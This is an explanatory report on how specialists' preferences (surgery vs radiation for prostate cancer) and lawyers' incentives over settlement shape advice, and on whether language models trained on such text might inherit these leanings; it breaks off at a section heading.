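Paramasivan, Strong and colleagues (2015) report in *A simple technique to identify key recruitment issues in randomised controlled trials* that recruiters in the pilot stage of ProtecT presented surgery first, then radiotherapy, and monitoring last. The recruiters spent less time on monitoring and sounded less enthusiastic about it, and very few men agreed to have their treatment chosen at random. Recruitment improved after researchers pointed out the imbalance and suggested other changes. The recruiters wanted men to join, so they were probably unaware of how they sounded.

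Paramasivan and colleagues then timed recordings from two other trials. In one, surgeons spent an average of 54 seconds describing standard surgery and almost two minutes on a less invasive procedure. Some of the patients had already had the standard operation and needed less explanation, so the difference may not be entirely due to bias. The other trial compared surgery with radiotherapy for a life-threatening cancer. The split in time between the two treatments varied across specialists and hospitals, and interviews showed that recruiters had trouble with equipoise.

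For *‘The trial is owned by the team, not by an individual’*, Strong, Paramasivan and colleagues (2016) interviewed 21 staff on a similar trial in oesophageal cancer. It may be the same trial, since the earlier paper kept its trials anonymous. All of them believed that the surgeons and oncologists describing the treatments favoured one of them. A research nurse thought the bias came through "subconsciously" in the way they talked. These are staff's impressions of their colleagues, and one surgeon who suspected an oncologist of preferring chemoradiotherapy admitted having "no evidence for it". Strong and colleagues also note that clinicians may be less confident explaining treatments they do not deliver. A surgeon who explains surgery more confidently than radiation could steer a patient without intending to.

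### Patients who arrive with a preference

Patients often have a treatment in mind before they see a specialist, so specialties can differ widely in what they recommend even if no doctor is biased. Suppose 100 men want surgery, 100 want radiation, and every doctor recommends what the patient wants. If 80 of the men who want surgery see a urologist and 20 see a radiation oncologist, and the reverse is true of the men who want radiation, urologists will recommend surgery to 80% of their patients and radiation oncologists to 20% of theirs.

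Now suppose urologists are biased and recommend surgery to one in five of the men who want radiation. The table shows what a researcher would find in each case, first if the men are sorted this way and then if all 200 see both specialists.

| Situation | Urologists recommending surgery | Radiation oncologists recommending surgery | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted, no bias | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
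| Sorted, biased urologists | 84% | 20% | 64 points |
| All see both, no bias | 50% | 50% | None |
| All see both, biased urologists | 60% | 50% | 10 points |

When different specialists see different kinds of patients, the gap between specialties is already large, and bias barely changes it. The Medicare records that Jang and colleagues analysed therefore cannot establish bias, but the paired consultations that Delaney and colleagues recorded can provide good evidence of it.

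In practice, patients are sorted among specialists. In the Ontario study, *The effect of selection and referral biases*, 85% of men who saw a radiation oncologist had intermediate- or high-risk cancer, compared with 73% of those who saw only a urologist. Even after the researchers matched the men on these broad risk categories, differences remained within these categories: 28% of the men who saw a radiation oncologist had a Gleason score of 6 or less, compared with 41% of the others. The researchers add that a man may take the referral itself as a sign that he needs treatment.

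Smaller surveys also fail to separate doctors' influence from patients' existing preferences. Reamer, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Influence of Men's Personality and Social Support on Treatment Decision-Making*, surveyed 160 men in the Detroit area. Those who had seen a radiation oncologist had six times the odds of choosing radiation over surgery, after adjustment for age, race, other illnesses and tumour risk, but not for what the men had wanted beforehand. They cite an earlier study of 167 patients, which concluded that such associations probably reflect both patients' preferences and doctors' bias.

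A patient's preference can come from a specialist. In the oesophageal trial, patients saw a surgeon first, and an oncologist told Strong and colleagues that many arrived with their minds made up, usually in favour of surgery. If the oncologist follows that preference, the surgeon's influence will look like the patient's own choice. Paired consultations do not remove this influence, though it would tend to make the two doctors' advice more alike and so hide some of the bias.

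### Knowing one's own results

Some of the remaining preference may be justified, because a urologist with unusually good results has reason to recommend surgery even when trials favour neither treatment. But she needs to have counted her results, since she may remember her successes better than her failures. She also needs to know how the local radiation oncologist's patients fare, because a good surgical record does not show that surgery is the better choice. Unusually good results cannot justify a whole specialty's preference, since most surgeons' results cannot be much better than the average for surgeons. This justification is also weak for trainees like those in the Veterans Affairs study, who have few results of their own.

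### Which causes could reach a language model

None of these studies tested a language model, so any conclusions about models are predictions. Money could indirectly affect a model trained on patient records from the practices that bought IMRT equipment. IMRT would be about two and a half times as common in records from after the purchase as in those from before it, and a patient's notes would be unlikely to mention the purchase. The model could learn that IMRT had become more common without learning why. If the payment rules then changed, urologists might go back to their old habits while the model went on recommending IMRT.

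A model could pick up specialists' habits of description more directly, because the order and length of their explanations are visible in the text it learns from. A model trained on transcripts like those from the ProtecT pilot might also mention monitoring last and say little about it. Raters with the same habits could score that answer highly, and asking them to be impartial may not help if they think they already are.

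Sorting could create bias in a model even if the doctors had none. In the example above, unbiased urologists recommend surgery to 80% of their patients because 80% want it. A model trained on records that left out what the men wanted might also recommend surgery about 80% of the time, which is too often for the 200 men as a whole, half of whom want radiation.

A surgeon's knowledge of their own results is the hardest to pass on. Individual complication rates are seldom published, and they apply only to that surgeon's patients. A chatbot therefore has only surgeons' confidence to rely on, unless a hospital puts its own surgeons' and radiation oncologists' results into the prompt. Those results would give the chatbot a legitimate reason to favour one treatment at that hospital.

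## Do lawyers show a similar bias over litigation and settlement?

Lawyers tend to overestimate their own side's chances, which can lead them to turn down good settlement offers. But there is little evidence that they prefer trials in general. Most civil cases settle, and some lawyers earn more by settling early than by going to court.

### A certain offer or an uncertain verdict

A plaintiff seeking damages often has to choose between a settlement now and a trial that could bring more money or none. One way to compare them is to multiply the likely award by the chance of winning, then subtract the cost of the trial. A plaintiff who badly needs the money, or hates risk, may sensibly settle for less than this amount. The choice is therefore often preference-sensitive, like the choice between surgery and radiation.

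Calandrillo (2024) works through an example in which a plaintiff seeks $100,000 and has a 60% chance of winning. Trial would cost her side $15,000. Her lawyer pays the trial costs and works for a contingency fee, which is one third of whatever she recovers and nothing if she loses. The table compares this with an hourly arrangement in which the client pays the $15,000, all of it for the lawyer's time.

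| | Contingency fee | Hourly fee |
|---|---|---|
| Client's average gain from a trial | $40,000 | $45,000 |
| Lowest offer that leaves the client as well off | $60,000 | $45,000 |
| Lawyer's average gain from a trial | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| Lowest offer that leaves the lawyer as well off | $15,000 | None |

An offer of $30,000 would pay the contingency-fee lawyer twice as much as a trial, but the client would keep only $20,000, half of what a trial would bring her on average. The hourly lawyer has the opposite incentive, because accepting a $50,000 offer that is good for the client costs the lawyer $15,000 in fees, unless another client can fill the time. Polinsky and Rubinfeld (2001), in *Aligning the Interests of Lawyers and Clients*, add that an hourly lawyer may spend more time on a case than the client would want, and a contingency-fee lawyer too little.

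American professional rules leave the decision to the client, but she usually depends on the lawyer's estimate of her chances. If the contingency-fee lawyer tells her she has a 30% chance of winning, her lowest acceptable offer falls from $60,000 to $30,000. She may also know little about the lawyer's incentives. *Competition and Contingency Fees* (Engstrom and Holland-Stergar, 2026) examined 500 injury lawyers' websites and found that only 4.4% gave any information about the usual fee. A language model trained on those websites would learn little about fees from them.

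It is less clear that lawyers act on these incentives. New York requires contingency-fee lawyers to report what each case brought in, and *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (Helland, Klerman and colleagues, 2017) analysed the reports for 2004 to 2013. Lawyers settled 84% of the cases, and the average recovery was almost exactly the same in settled and litigated cases. If lawyers were settling for too little, we might expect settlements to bring in less. But the two groups of cases may have differed in strength, so this is only weak evidence that lawyers were not doing so. On hourly fees, *How Lawyers' Intuitions Prolong Litigation* (Wistrich and Rachlinski, 2013) argues that greed cannot explain why so many cases settle only on the eve of trial, and puts more weight on errors of judgement.

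### Offers that turned out to be better than the verdict

Kiser, Asher and McShane's *Let's Not Make a Deal* (2008) compared the settlement offers each side refused with what a jury, judge or arbitrator later awarded in 2,054 Californian cases reported between November 2002 and December 2005. It counted a side as making an "error" if the result was no better for that side than the last offer it had refused. CCCBA's *A Mediation Skills Workshop*, a county bar association's training handout, reprints the study in full.

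| | Plaintiff made an error | Defendant made an error | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 61.2% | 24.3% | 14.5% |
| Average cost of the error | $43,100 | $1,140,000 | – |
| Average final offer from the defendant | $48,700 | $222,400 | $191,300 |
| Average final demand from the plaintiff | $565,800 | $770,900 | $918,600 |
| Average award | $5,700 | $1,910,900 | $467,800 |

Plaintiffs made errors far more often, but defendants' errors cost about 26 times as much on average. Three earlier American studies had found similar error rates, 56% to 65% of cases for plaintiffs and 23% to 26% for defendants.

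The 61.2% figure overstates how often plaintiffs chose badly. If a defendant offered nothing and the plaintiff won nothing, the study counted an error by the plaintiff, who had no offer to accept. It also judged decisions by their results, so a good decision could count as an error. The hourly client in the example would be right to refuse $40,000, but she would lose at trial 40% of the time, and the study would then count her refusal as an error. But the comparison also left out what each side spent on its own lawyers, so it missed errors by plaintiffs who beat the offer by less than the trial cost them.

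Across all three groups, the average award was about $536,000, the average final offer about $112,000 and the average final demand about $667,000. Before legal costs, plaintiffs as a group therefore got far more at trial than they would have by accepting the final offers, and defendants as a group paid less than the plaintiffs had demanded. A small number of very large awards raised the average, though, and most individual plaintiffs would have done at least as well by settling. A lawyer who advised them to refuse an offer may have been biased, or may have been recommending a gamble worth taking.

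The study also included only cases in which negotiations had failed. If a lawyer settled nineteen cases and took one to trial, only the trial could appear in the data. Kiser and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to cases that settle.

Plaintiffs' error rates across types of case do not fit a simple explanation based on fees. Plaintiffs made errors in 81% of medical malpractice cases and 53% of personal injury cases, where contingency fees are common, compared with 44% of contract cases, where they are uncommon. If contingency-fee lawyers were too eager to settle, their clients should have turned down fewer good offers. But malpractice plaintiffs won only about a fifth of their cases, so the difference may come from the type of case rather than how the lawyers charged.

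### How lawyers predict their own results

A lawyer with no financial reason to prefer a trial may still recommend one after overestimating the client's chances of winning. Suppose the defendant in Calandrillo's example thinks the plaintiff has a 40% chance of winning and expects to spend $20,000 on a trial. He should be willing to pay up to $60,000 to settle. The plaintiff, if she pays her lawyer by the hour, should accept anything above $45,000, so the two can agree on an amount. But if her lawyer puts her chances at 80% instead of 60%, her minimum rises to $65,000, which is more than the defendant is willing to pay.

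Being on one side of a lawsuit can by itself change a person's estimate of the outcome. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes experiments in which people were randomly assigned to be plaintiff or defendant and then read the same case file. On average, the plaintiffs predicted that the judge would award almost twice as much as the defendants predicted. Because the roles were random, stronger cases could not explain the plaintiffs' higher predictions. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to people evaluating the information selectively.

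In *Creating Convergence*, 98 business students negotiated in pairs over a $100,000 claim from a road accident. They had 30 minutes to settle, and legal fees mounted as they talked. If they failed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied. The plaintiff's prediction of the award was higher than the defendant's by an average of $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that did not. Babcock and colleagues asked the negotiators in half the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own side's case before negotiating. Only 4% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. In earlier experiments, telling people about the bias had not helped.

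The participants were students, and a practising lawyer might have learned to correct for the bias. *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, 2010) tested this on real cases. It asked 481 American lawyers to each choose a case they expected to go to trial, name the least they would regard as a win, and estimate their chance of achieving it. The average estimate was 64%, but only 57% achieved their goal. In civil cases, plaintiffs' and defendants' lawyers were equally confident, at 65%, but 52% of plaintiffs' lawyers reached their goal compared with 63% of defendants' lawyers, so most of the overconfidence was on the plaintiffs' side.

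Lawyers with more than ten years in practice gave estimates that were no more accurate than the rest. Asking lawyers, before they gave their estimates, why they might fail did not help either, although a similar exercise had worked well with the business students. One possible reason is that lawyers already know the weak points of their cases and are used to discounting them. They may also learn little from their results, since two thirds of the 208 lawyers who missed their goal were pleased with the outcome.

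Spamann (2024) repeats the objection that lawyers partly choose which side to work for. A lawyer who takes a case because it looks strong will be too confident whenever that first impression was wrong, even if representing the client added nothing to that confidence. The student experiments rule this out by assigning sides at random, and Spamann notes that other researchers have since replicated them. Together, the two kinds of study make it likely that taking a side distorts lawyers' predictions, but they don't establish by how much.

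### Is this the same as specialty bias?

A lawyer's overconfidence in a client's case differs somewhat from a urologist's preference for surgery because it favours a client rather than a treatment. It can make a trial more likely, but it can also lead the lawyer to negotiate harder and then settle. Litigators also usually handle both negotiation and trial, so they don't lose the client to a competitor either way, whereas a surgeon loses a patient who chooses radiation.

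The legal equivalent of the paired prostate consultations would be to send the same client to a trial lawyer and to a mediator, who helps the two sides reach a settlement. None of the studies described here did this. The nearest comparison is in *Let's Not Make a Deal*, where Kiser and colleagues also examined 369 cases in which one side's lawyer was also a mediator. Plaintiffs represented by these lawyers made errors in 48.5% of cases, compared with 61.2% in the main sample. We would expect such a gap if lawyers who also mediate are more open to settlement. But these cases came from a much longer period, 1985 to 2006, and mediators may take on different clients. The gap might also reflect skill at judging cases rather than a preference for settling them.

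Other evidence suggests that lawyers make settlement more likely. Guthrie and Korobkin, in *Psychology, Economics, and Settlement*, report experiments suggesting that lawyers compare settlement and trial in a more calculating way than other people do, and so increase the number of cases that settle. *Bargaining Impediments and Settlement Behavior* argues that lawyers are as responsible for the high settlement rate as for the frequency of trials. Canadian Lawyer describes research in which lawyers judged a proposal from one side's point of view, and those advising plaintiffs would accept 10% to 20% less than the expected value. This preference for certainty is the opposite of what a bias towards trial would produce.

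The high overall settlement rate also makes it hard to believe that lawyers have a strong general bias towards trial. *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (1993), an early paper in the series of experiments, cites an estimate that 95% of civil disputes settle. The New York figure of 84% is lower, perhaps partly because some cases end when a client gives up or a court dismisses the claim. Lawyers' advice could still be biased, since some of the remaining cases should perhaps have settled too.

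### What a language model could learn from court cases

A language model could acquire a bias towards litigation even if lawyers had none, because cases that settle before trial usually leave no judgment to publish. Babcock and colleagues point out that trials are prominent in the media and in reported case law, although only about 5% of disputes that enter the courts reach one. A model trained only on trial judgments would see none of the disputes that settled before trial. This gap in the record could matter more than lawyers' own preferences, whereas in medicine the concern is mainly what specialists choose to write.

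The missing cases could also distort a model's estimates of what claims are worth. According to *Settlement* (2012), a chapter in a legal encyclopedia, less serious cases tend to settle in bargaining, while more serious ones may go to court. If so, a model that learned from judgments would overestimate the value of an ordinary claim and might advise a plaintiff to refuse a fair offer. But Helland and colleagues found almost equal average recoveries in New York, so the distortion may be small in some courts. In medical malpractice, where Kiser and colleagues found that plaintiffs usually lost, the distortion could even be reversed. A model trained mostly on defeats might advise a client with a good claim to accept too little.

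These predictions concern one kind of text, but models also learn from legal textbooks, news reports and advice pages, many of which may recommend settling. The balance between these sources could matter as much as the selection of cases for trial.

Researchers have begun to use language models to predict settlement, which is a different task from advising on it. *Learning Dispute Structure for Settlement Prediction in Financial ADR* (2026) uses 10,307 financial disputes handled outside the courts. The researchers gave a language model the texts from the complainant and the respondent and asked it to classify the dispute and estimate how likely it was to settle. They also gave it the five most similar past cases and their outcomes, because the two texts alone might not make clear what counted as a settlement.

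That design cannot isolate a bias towards trial or settlement. A model could predict correctly that most complainants will settle and still advise each of them not to. The past cases in the prompt would also make it hard to distinguish what the model learned in training from what it picked up from those cases.

A more direct test could use the hourly client from the example, who cares only about her average gain and should accept anything above $45,000. Researchers could give a model her chances and costs, vary the offer, and note where its advice changes from refusing to accepting. Telling her to refuse $55,000 would show a lean towards trial, and telling her to accept $35,000 would show a lean towards settlement. The researchers would also need to repeat the test with the facts of the case instead of her chances, because a model that does the arithmetic correctly could still overestimate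 her chances.

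## Does the medical literature favour its authors' own treatments?

Urologists who compare surgery with radiation for prostate cancer mostly conclude that surgery is better, while radiation oncologists mostly conclude that neither is better. Urologists also publish more of these comparisons, so a simple count of published conclusions favours surgery. It is less certain that a language model would inherit this preference. In experiments, models respond strongly to how often a claim appears and often fail to discount weak or repeated evidence, but none tested the choice between surgery and radiation.

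### Who writes the comparisons

Few studies have assigned men to surgery or radiation at random, as ProtecT did. In most studies, researchers look back through the records of men who had one treatment or the other. Wenzel and colleagues note that most of this research relies on large databases, such as the American National Cancer Database, and that its results vary.

The authors' specialty may explain some of that variation. *Assessment of Non-Randomized Comparisons of Radical Prostatectomy vs. Radiation Therapy*, a 2025 conference poster by El Kouzi, Kouzy and colleagues, reviewed 105 papers published between 1993 and 2024. For each, it recorded whether the first or senior author was a urologist or a radiation oncologist, and which treatment the paper favoured on cancer control, spread or survival. It did not count side effects.

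| Conclusion | Urologist-led papers | Radiation-oncologist-led papers | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery better | 45 (62.5%) | 5 (15.2%) | 50 (47.6%) |
| Radiation better | 8 (11.1%) | 5 (15.2%) | 13 (12.4%) |
| Neither better | 19 (26.4%) | 23 (69.7%) | 42 (40.0%) |
| Total | 72 | 33 | 105 |

The difference between the specialties is very unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.0001). As in the recorded consultations, urologists favoured their own treatment more strongly than radiation oncologists did. Papers led by radiation oncologists favoured surgery as often as radiation. Urologists led eight of the 13 papers that favoured radiation, but only because they led more papers overall.

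If each paper counts as one vote, surgery leads with 47.6%, against 40.0% for "neither". If the same papers are weighted so that each specialty gets half the votes, "neither" leads with about 48% (the average of 26.4% and 69.7%), against about 39% for surgery (the average of 62.5% and 15.2%). With one vote per paper and these rates, surgery leads whenever urologists write more than about 60% of the papers, and they wrote 69%.

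Weighting the two specialties equally may not give the right answer, because the truth need not lie halfway between them. "Neither" agrees with the ProtecT trial, but that doesn't prove radiation oncologists were more impartial. If the records tend to make surgery look better, a radiation oncologist would also welcome a result of "no difference".

Patient records may well make surgery look better than it is, because surgeons operate on men who are fit enough for an operation, and such men tend to live longer whatever treatment they have. Hekman, Barrett and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Clinical Trials Comparing Radiation Therapy Versus Radical Prostatectomy*, attribute the conflicting results to flaws of this kind, including selection bias and unmeasured differences between patients. In the randomised trials they reviewed, cancer-free and overall survival were equal at ten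 years. A urologist could therefore have analysed flawed data in good faith and concluded that surgery was better. But radiation oncologists had the same kinds of data and seldom reached that conclusion. The two specialties may have chosen different patients, adjusted for different factors or described similar results differently, and we cannot tell which from the poster.

Five of the eight reviewers listed a radiation oncology department or division as their affiliation, and the other three listed only a hospital. Deciding whether a paper's conclusion favoured a treatment required judgement, and a radiation oncologist might read a urologist's hedged conclusion as more enthusiastic about surgery than the urologist intended. El Kouzi and colleagues also excluded papers whose lead authors included both a urologist and a radiation oncologist. Those papers may be more balanced, in which case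 the table exaggerates the division in the literature as a whole.

### Guidelines and randomised trials

Even when a panel writes a guideline, its recommendations may depend on who sits on the panel. Norris, Burda and colleagues (2012), in *Author's specialty and conflicts of interest contribute to conflicting guidelines*, examined 12 guidelines, with 178 physician authors, on mammography (X-ray screening for breast cancer) for women aged 40 to 49 at average risk. Eight recommended routine screening, and five of those had a radiologist among their authors. None of the other four did. Primary care doctors made up 38% of authors on the guidelines that recommended routine screening and 90% on the others.

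Radiologists interpret mammograms, so specialty bias would produce this pattern. But the sample was only 12 guidelines. Norris and colleagues estimated that the odds of a recommendation for routine screening were about six times as high when the panel included a radiologist, but the data are also consistent with no effect (P = 0.14). The difference in primary care doctors is harder to attribute to chance (P = 0.01). Neither result shows which panels were right, or that the doctors' specialties caused the recommendations, because an organisation that already supports screening may be more likely to invite radiologists.

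Psychotherapy researchers have studied a similar problem in far more detail, and in trials that compare treatments directly. They use the term "allegiance" for a researcher's belief that one treatment is superior. Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues (2016) cite a 1999 analysis in which researchers' allegiances explained 69% of the variance in outcomes. Later meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, gave different estimates of the effect's size, so Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013) combined 30 meta-analyses in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*. The Society of Clinical Psychology's *The Problem of Researcher Allegiance in Psychotherapy Research* describes the resulting effect as moderate and rather robust.

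Researchers may believe in a therapy because it works better, so a link between their belief and their results is not necessarily bias. *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?* (Munder, Flückiger and colleagues, 2012) sets out this explanation. In *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis*, a meta-analysis of 79 comparisons of therapies for depression or post-traumatic stress disorder, the link between allegiance and outcome varied with the methodological quality of the comparison. There would be less reason for quality to matter if allegiance only reflected a therapy's real superiority.

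The newest evidence is weaker. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* (Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) examined 50 studies that compared humanistic therapy, which emphasises empathy and self-understanding, with other approaches. Only 10% of the studies showed an allegiance to humanistic therapy. Allegiance had a statistically significant effect in two of five outcome comparisons, and Schünemann and colleagues concluded that it mattered less than they had expected. For patients' symptoms, though, the estimated effect was about the same at the end of treatment (0.18 standard deviations) as at follow-up (0.21), but only the latter was significant. The study may have been too small to detect a modest effect reliably.

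Schünemann and colleagues also describe how a preference could bias a randomised trial. Many researchers used humanistic therapy as the control treatment, and only about half of the humanistic treatments met basic standards, such as using trained therapists or an established manual. Patients assigned to a poor version of a therapy will probably do worse than patients assigned to a good version of its rival, and randomisation cannot correct for this. A trial of surgery against radiation is less prone to this problem if surgeons perform the operations and radiation oncologists deliver the radiation.

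### What a model learns from the volume of text

If urologists publish twice as many comparisons of surgery and radiation as radiation oncologists do, a language model's pretraining data will contain the urologists' conclusions more often, and the model may favour surgery as a result.

Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, searched the text collections used to train several open models. The models were better at interpreting clinical abbreviations that appeared more often in these collections. How often doctors use an abbreviation was a poor guide to how often it appeared there. In a set of hospital notes, "EOMI" (normal eye movements) occurs 179,351 times and "GBM" (a type of brain tumour) 1,824 times. In one training collection, an estimated 875 documents used "EOMI" in that sense, while 204,479 used "GBM".

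Jia and colleagues also studied 12 disputed or debunked claims, including the claim that vaccines cause autism. They found that a non-negligible share of the documents supported such claims and that models sometimes repeated them. This is the closest evidence that a model can pick up a medical opinion from the amount of text supporting it, but a debunked claim about vaccines is very different from a choice on which specialists reasonably disagree. Researchers could apply the same method to prostate cancer by counting the documents in a training collection that favour surgery, radiation or neither.

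Opposing camps would only partly cancel each other out in this literature, because the verdicts lean towards surgery overall. The most common verdict is "neither", but even with the specialties weighted equally, about 39% of verdicts favour surgery, three times the share that favour radiation (about 13%).

The preferences could also cancel out in two different ways. A model might learn to tell every patient that both treatments are reasonable. Or it might learn both preferences and recommend surgery in some conversations and radiation in others. Its advice would then be balanced on average but one-sided for each patient.

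Krestnikov's experiments in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) make the second outcome plausible. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on contradictory mathematics, in which each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then divided the probability the model gave the correct solution by the total probability it gave that solution and all the possible wrong ones. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

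A model with 86 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers) scored 59% when the errors were random, so training had partly filtered them out. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, models of every size scored between 43.5% and 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the scores below 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. However, training did produce some preference for the correct solution over one other kind of consistent rule.

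A specialty's preference is more like a consistent rule than a random error, since it leads to the same kind of recommendation in case after case. Krestnikov's results suggest that learning to predict text would not by itself remove it. But the models were tiny by current standards, and a choice that depends on a patient's values, unlike a mathematics problem, has no correct answer for a model to work out.

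In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested averaging more directly, in the stage after pretraining. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups of Americans, divided by political party, education or religion, gave different answers. They then trained models on 11 mixtures of those answers, from all one group's to all the other's in steps of 10%.

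When the models answered directly, a group with most of the training examples got an even larger share of the answers. Picking the most probable answer does not fully explain this, because the pattern remained when Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers roughly matched each group's share of the training examples. On questions the training had not covered, the models still moved towards the larger group, but less far.

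The larger group's advantage persisted in both cases. If the same holds for medical opinions, a chatbot that answers at once could favour surgery more than the literature does, and one that reasons first would come closer to the literature's balance. This is a considerable extrapolation, because Liu and colleagues used models with seven or eight billion parameters, asked each survey question in 25 wordings and offered a fixed set of answers. The training method also affected exaggeration more than the choice of model or the topic did.

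Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Formality is Favored* that when training texts conflict, models learn more readily from formal writing and from writing with fewer spelling mistakes. They trace this to features that mark a text as consistent with most of the training data. Such a preference could give a journal article more weight than a forum post, but it would do little to favour a urologist's article over a radiation oncologist's, because both are formal and carefully edited.

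### Can models weigh the quality of evidence?

A model's training text probably includes ProtecT's results and a lot of commentary on them. If the model gave a large randomised trial much more weight than a study of hospital records, it would matter less that urologists had published more of the weaker studies. So far, the tests give limited reason to expect models to weigh evidence this way.

*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested 22 open models on short medical claims with known grades of evidence. A simple statistical method could estimate the grade from a model's internal activity with moderate success (a median of 71.8, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect). When asked to state the grade, however, the models did no better than chance. The internal signal came largely from the wording of the claims and did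 not carry over to other medical topics. The models may have learned how people phrase well-supported claims without being able to judge the support. But they saw only the claims, and a model that could read the studies might do better.

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 284 questions from reviews by Cochrane, an organisation whose experts assess all the evidence on a treatment. The models read the papers that the experts had used. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the experts' conclusion 62% of the time. It matched on 92% of questions when every paper on its own pointed to the experts' answer, and on 41% when none did. Polzak and colleagues concluded that models were not sceptical enough of weak studies, even when prompted to grade the evidence.

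Part of the gap between 92% and 41% may come from misread papers rather than a failure to weigh evidence. Polzak and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 itself to decide what each paper supported, and it may have misread the papers in some of the cases where none seemed to agree with the experts. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models count a second paper from the same trial as new evidence. In one case, the researchers gave a model the main report of a trial of erenumab, a migraine drug, and then added either a later analysis of the same trial or the report of a separate trial. When asked directly which of the two was independent, GPT-5.5, a newer model, was right in all ten attempts. But when asked to assess the combined evidence, it labelled the later analysis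 as independent support in all five attempts. The same thing happened with an asthma drug and a kidney disease drug.

GPT-5.5 did recognise exact repeats, ignore positive results from the wrong kind of patient and take account of results that contradicted a claim. When Krishna and colleagues instructed it to group papers by trial, its error rate on two further topics fell from four in five to zero. Even with this instruction, two smaller models still made the error every time. The test covered only 14 selected topics, and a model can miscount the supporting trials and still reach the right overall verdict.

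This error matters for the prostate cancer papers because many of them probably include the same men. El Kouzi and colleagues found that 38% of the 105 papers analysed national databases. Papers that use the same database are not independent evidence, and any flaw in its records could affect all of them. A model that counted each paper separately would overestimate the support for whichever treatment did better in those records.

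Repetition can have a similar effect. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models conflicting facts about invented people and places and named a source for each. The models usually favoured a government body's version over a social media user's. But when the user's version appeared twice, all 13 favoured it, and the repetition shifted their answers by about 30 percentage points on average. Crediting that version to two users but printing it only once made a difference of about 6 points. So the models responded mainly to repeated text and much less to the number of people who agreed. Schuster and colleagues did not let the models reason before answering, and reasoning might have reduced the effect.

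Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, found something similar with web pages on 1,635 controversial questions. Paraphrases of a single document that contradicted a model's initial answer changed that answer in 70% to 77% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 63% to 68% for distinct documents. When an answer did change, however, it took more paraphrases than distinct documents to change it.

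Both experiments concern documents in the prompt, so they are most relevant to chatbots that search the literature before they answer. A model may treat its training text differently. Naphade's results suggest that searching does not free a chatbot from a preference it acquired in training. When the four models read a realistic mixture of documents for and against, they changed only 10% to 22% of their initial answers, and larger models generally moved less than smaller ones. A chatbot that already leaned towards surgery could read a balanced set of papers and still recommend surgery.

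## Do language models favour one specialty's treatment by default?

No published study seems to have directly tested whether a language model prefers surgery or radiation when nothing in the prompt favours either. The most closely related studies have found that models differ in how readily they recommend treatment, and that most give almost the same answer each time they are asked a question on which doctors disagree. Neither finding shows that models prefer one specialty's treatment.

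### What a direct test needs

A direct test would start with written cases in which the evidence favours neither treatment, such as men with low- or intermediate-risk prostate cancer like those in the ProtecT trial. To measure the model's default orientation, the prompt would give it no profession and no patient preference. Even an instruction to answer as an experienced physician would assign a role. A question such as "Would you irradiate this man?" is also unsuitable because it mentions only one treatment.

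Researchers would need to swap the order of the options too, since a model may favour whichever comes first. Suppose a model recommends surgery in 70% of its answers when the prompt lists surgery first, but in 50% when the same prompt lists radiation first. A researcher who always listed surgery first would report 70%, while averaging the two orders gives 60%.

Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Asking once cannot distinguish a model that recommends surgery 95% of the time from one that recommends it 55% of the time. But repeated runs cannot replace a larger set of cases. A hundred answers about each of 12 men still cover only 12 cases, and an odd phrase in one man's description could affect all hundred answers about him.

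Urologists and radiation oncologists would then answer the same cases in the same format, so researchers could see which specialty the model resembles. They would also have to compare the model's answers with trial evidence. Since ProtecT does not favour surgery over radiation, a model that consistently recommended surgery would be favouring it without support from the trial, even if its answers matched the urologists' exactly.

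The options should include active surveillance, because a preference for treating is different from a preference for one specialty's treatment. The table shows 100 answers from each of three invented models.

| Invented model | Surgery | Radiation | Surveillance | Surgery's share of treatments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 40 | 50% |
| B | 45 | 45 | 10 | 50% |
| C | 48 | 12 | 40 | 80% |

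Model B recommends treatment far more often than Model A but refers men equally to surgeons and radiation oncologists. Model C recommends treatment no more often than Model A, but when it does, it refers four in five men to a surgeon. A study that compared only treatment with surveillance would detect Model B's higher treatment rate but not Model C's bias toward surgery.

Existing studies of language models and prostate cancer have measured accuracy and agreement with guidelines, not whether models favour surgery or radiation. In a poster published by ESTRO, two radiation oncologists marked each model's answers as incorrect, partially correct or fully correct. The six models, which included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, differed significantly only in predicting survival. The abstract doesn't report how often each model put surgery or radiation first. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to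 Code a Decision-Making Aid* describes earlier work by the same team in which ChatGPT 4.0 agreed perfectly with European urology guidelines. That is reassuring about its knowledge, but where a guideline accepts both treatments, a model could recommend surgery every time and still agree with the guideline. Developers have since released newer models.

### Default aggressiveness in four models

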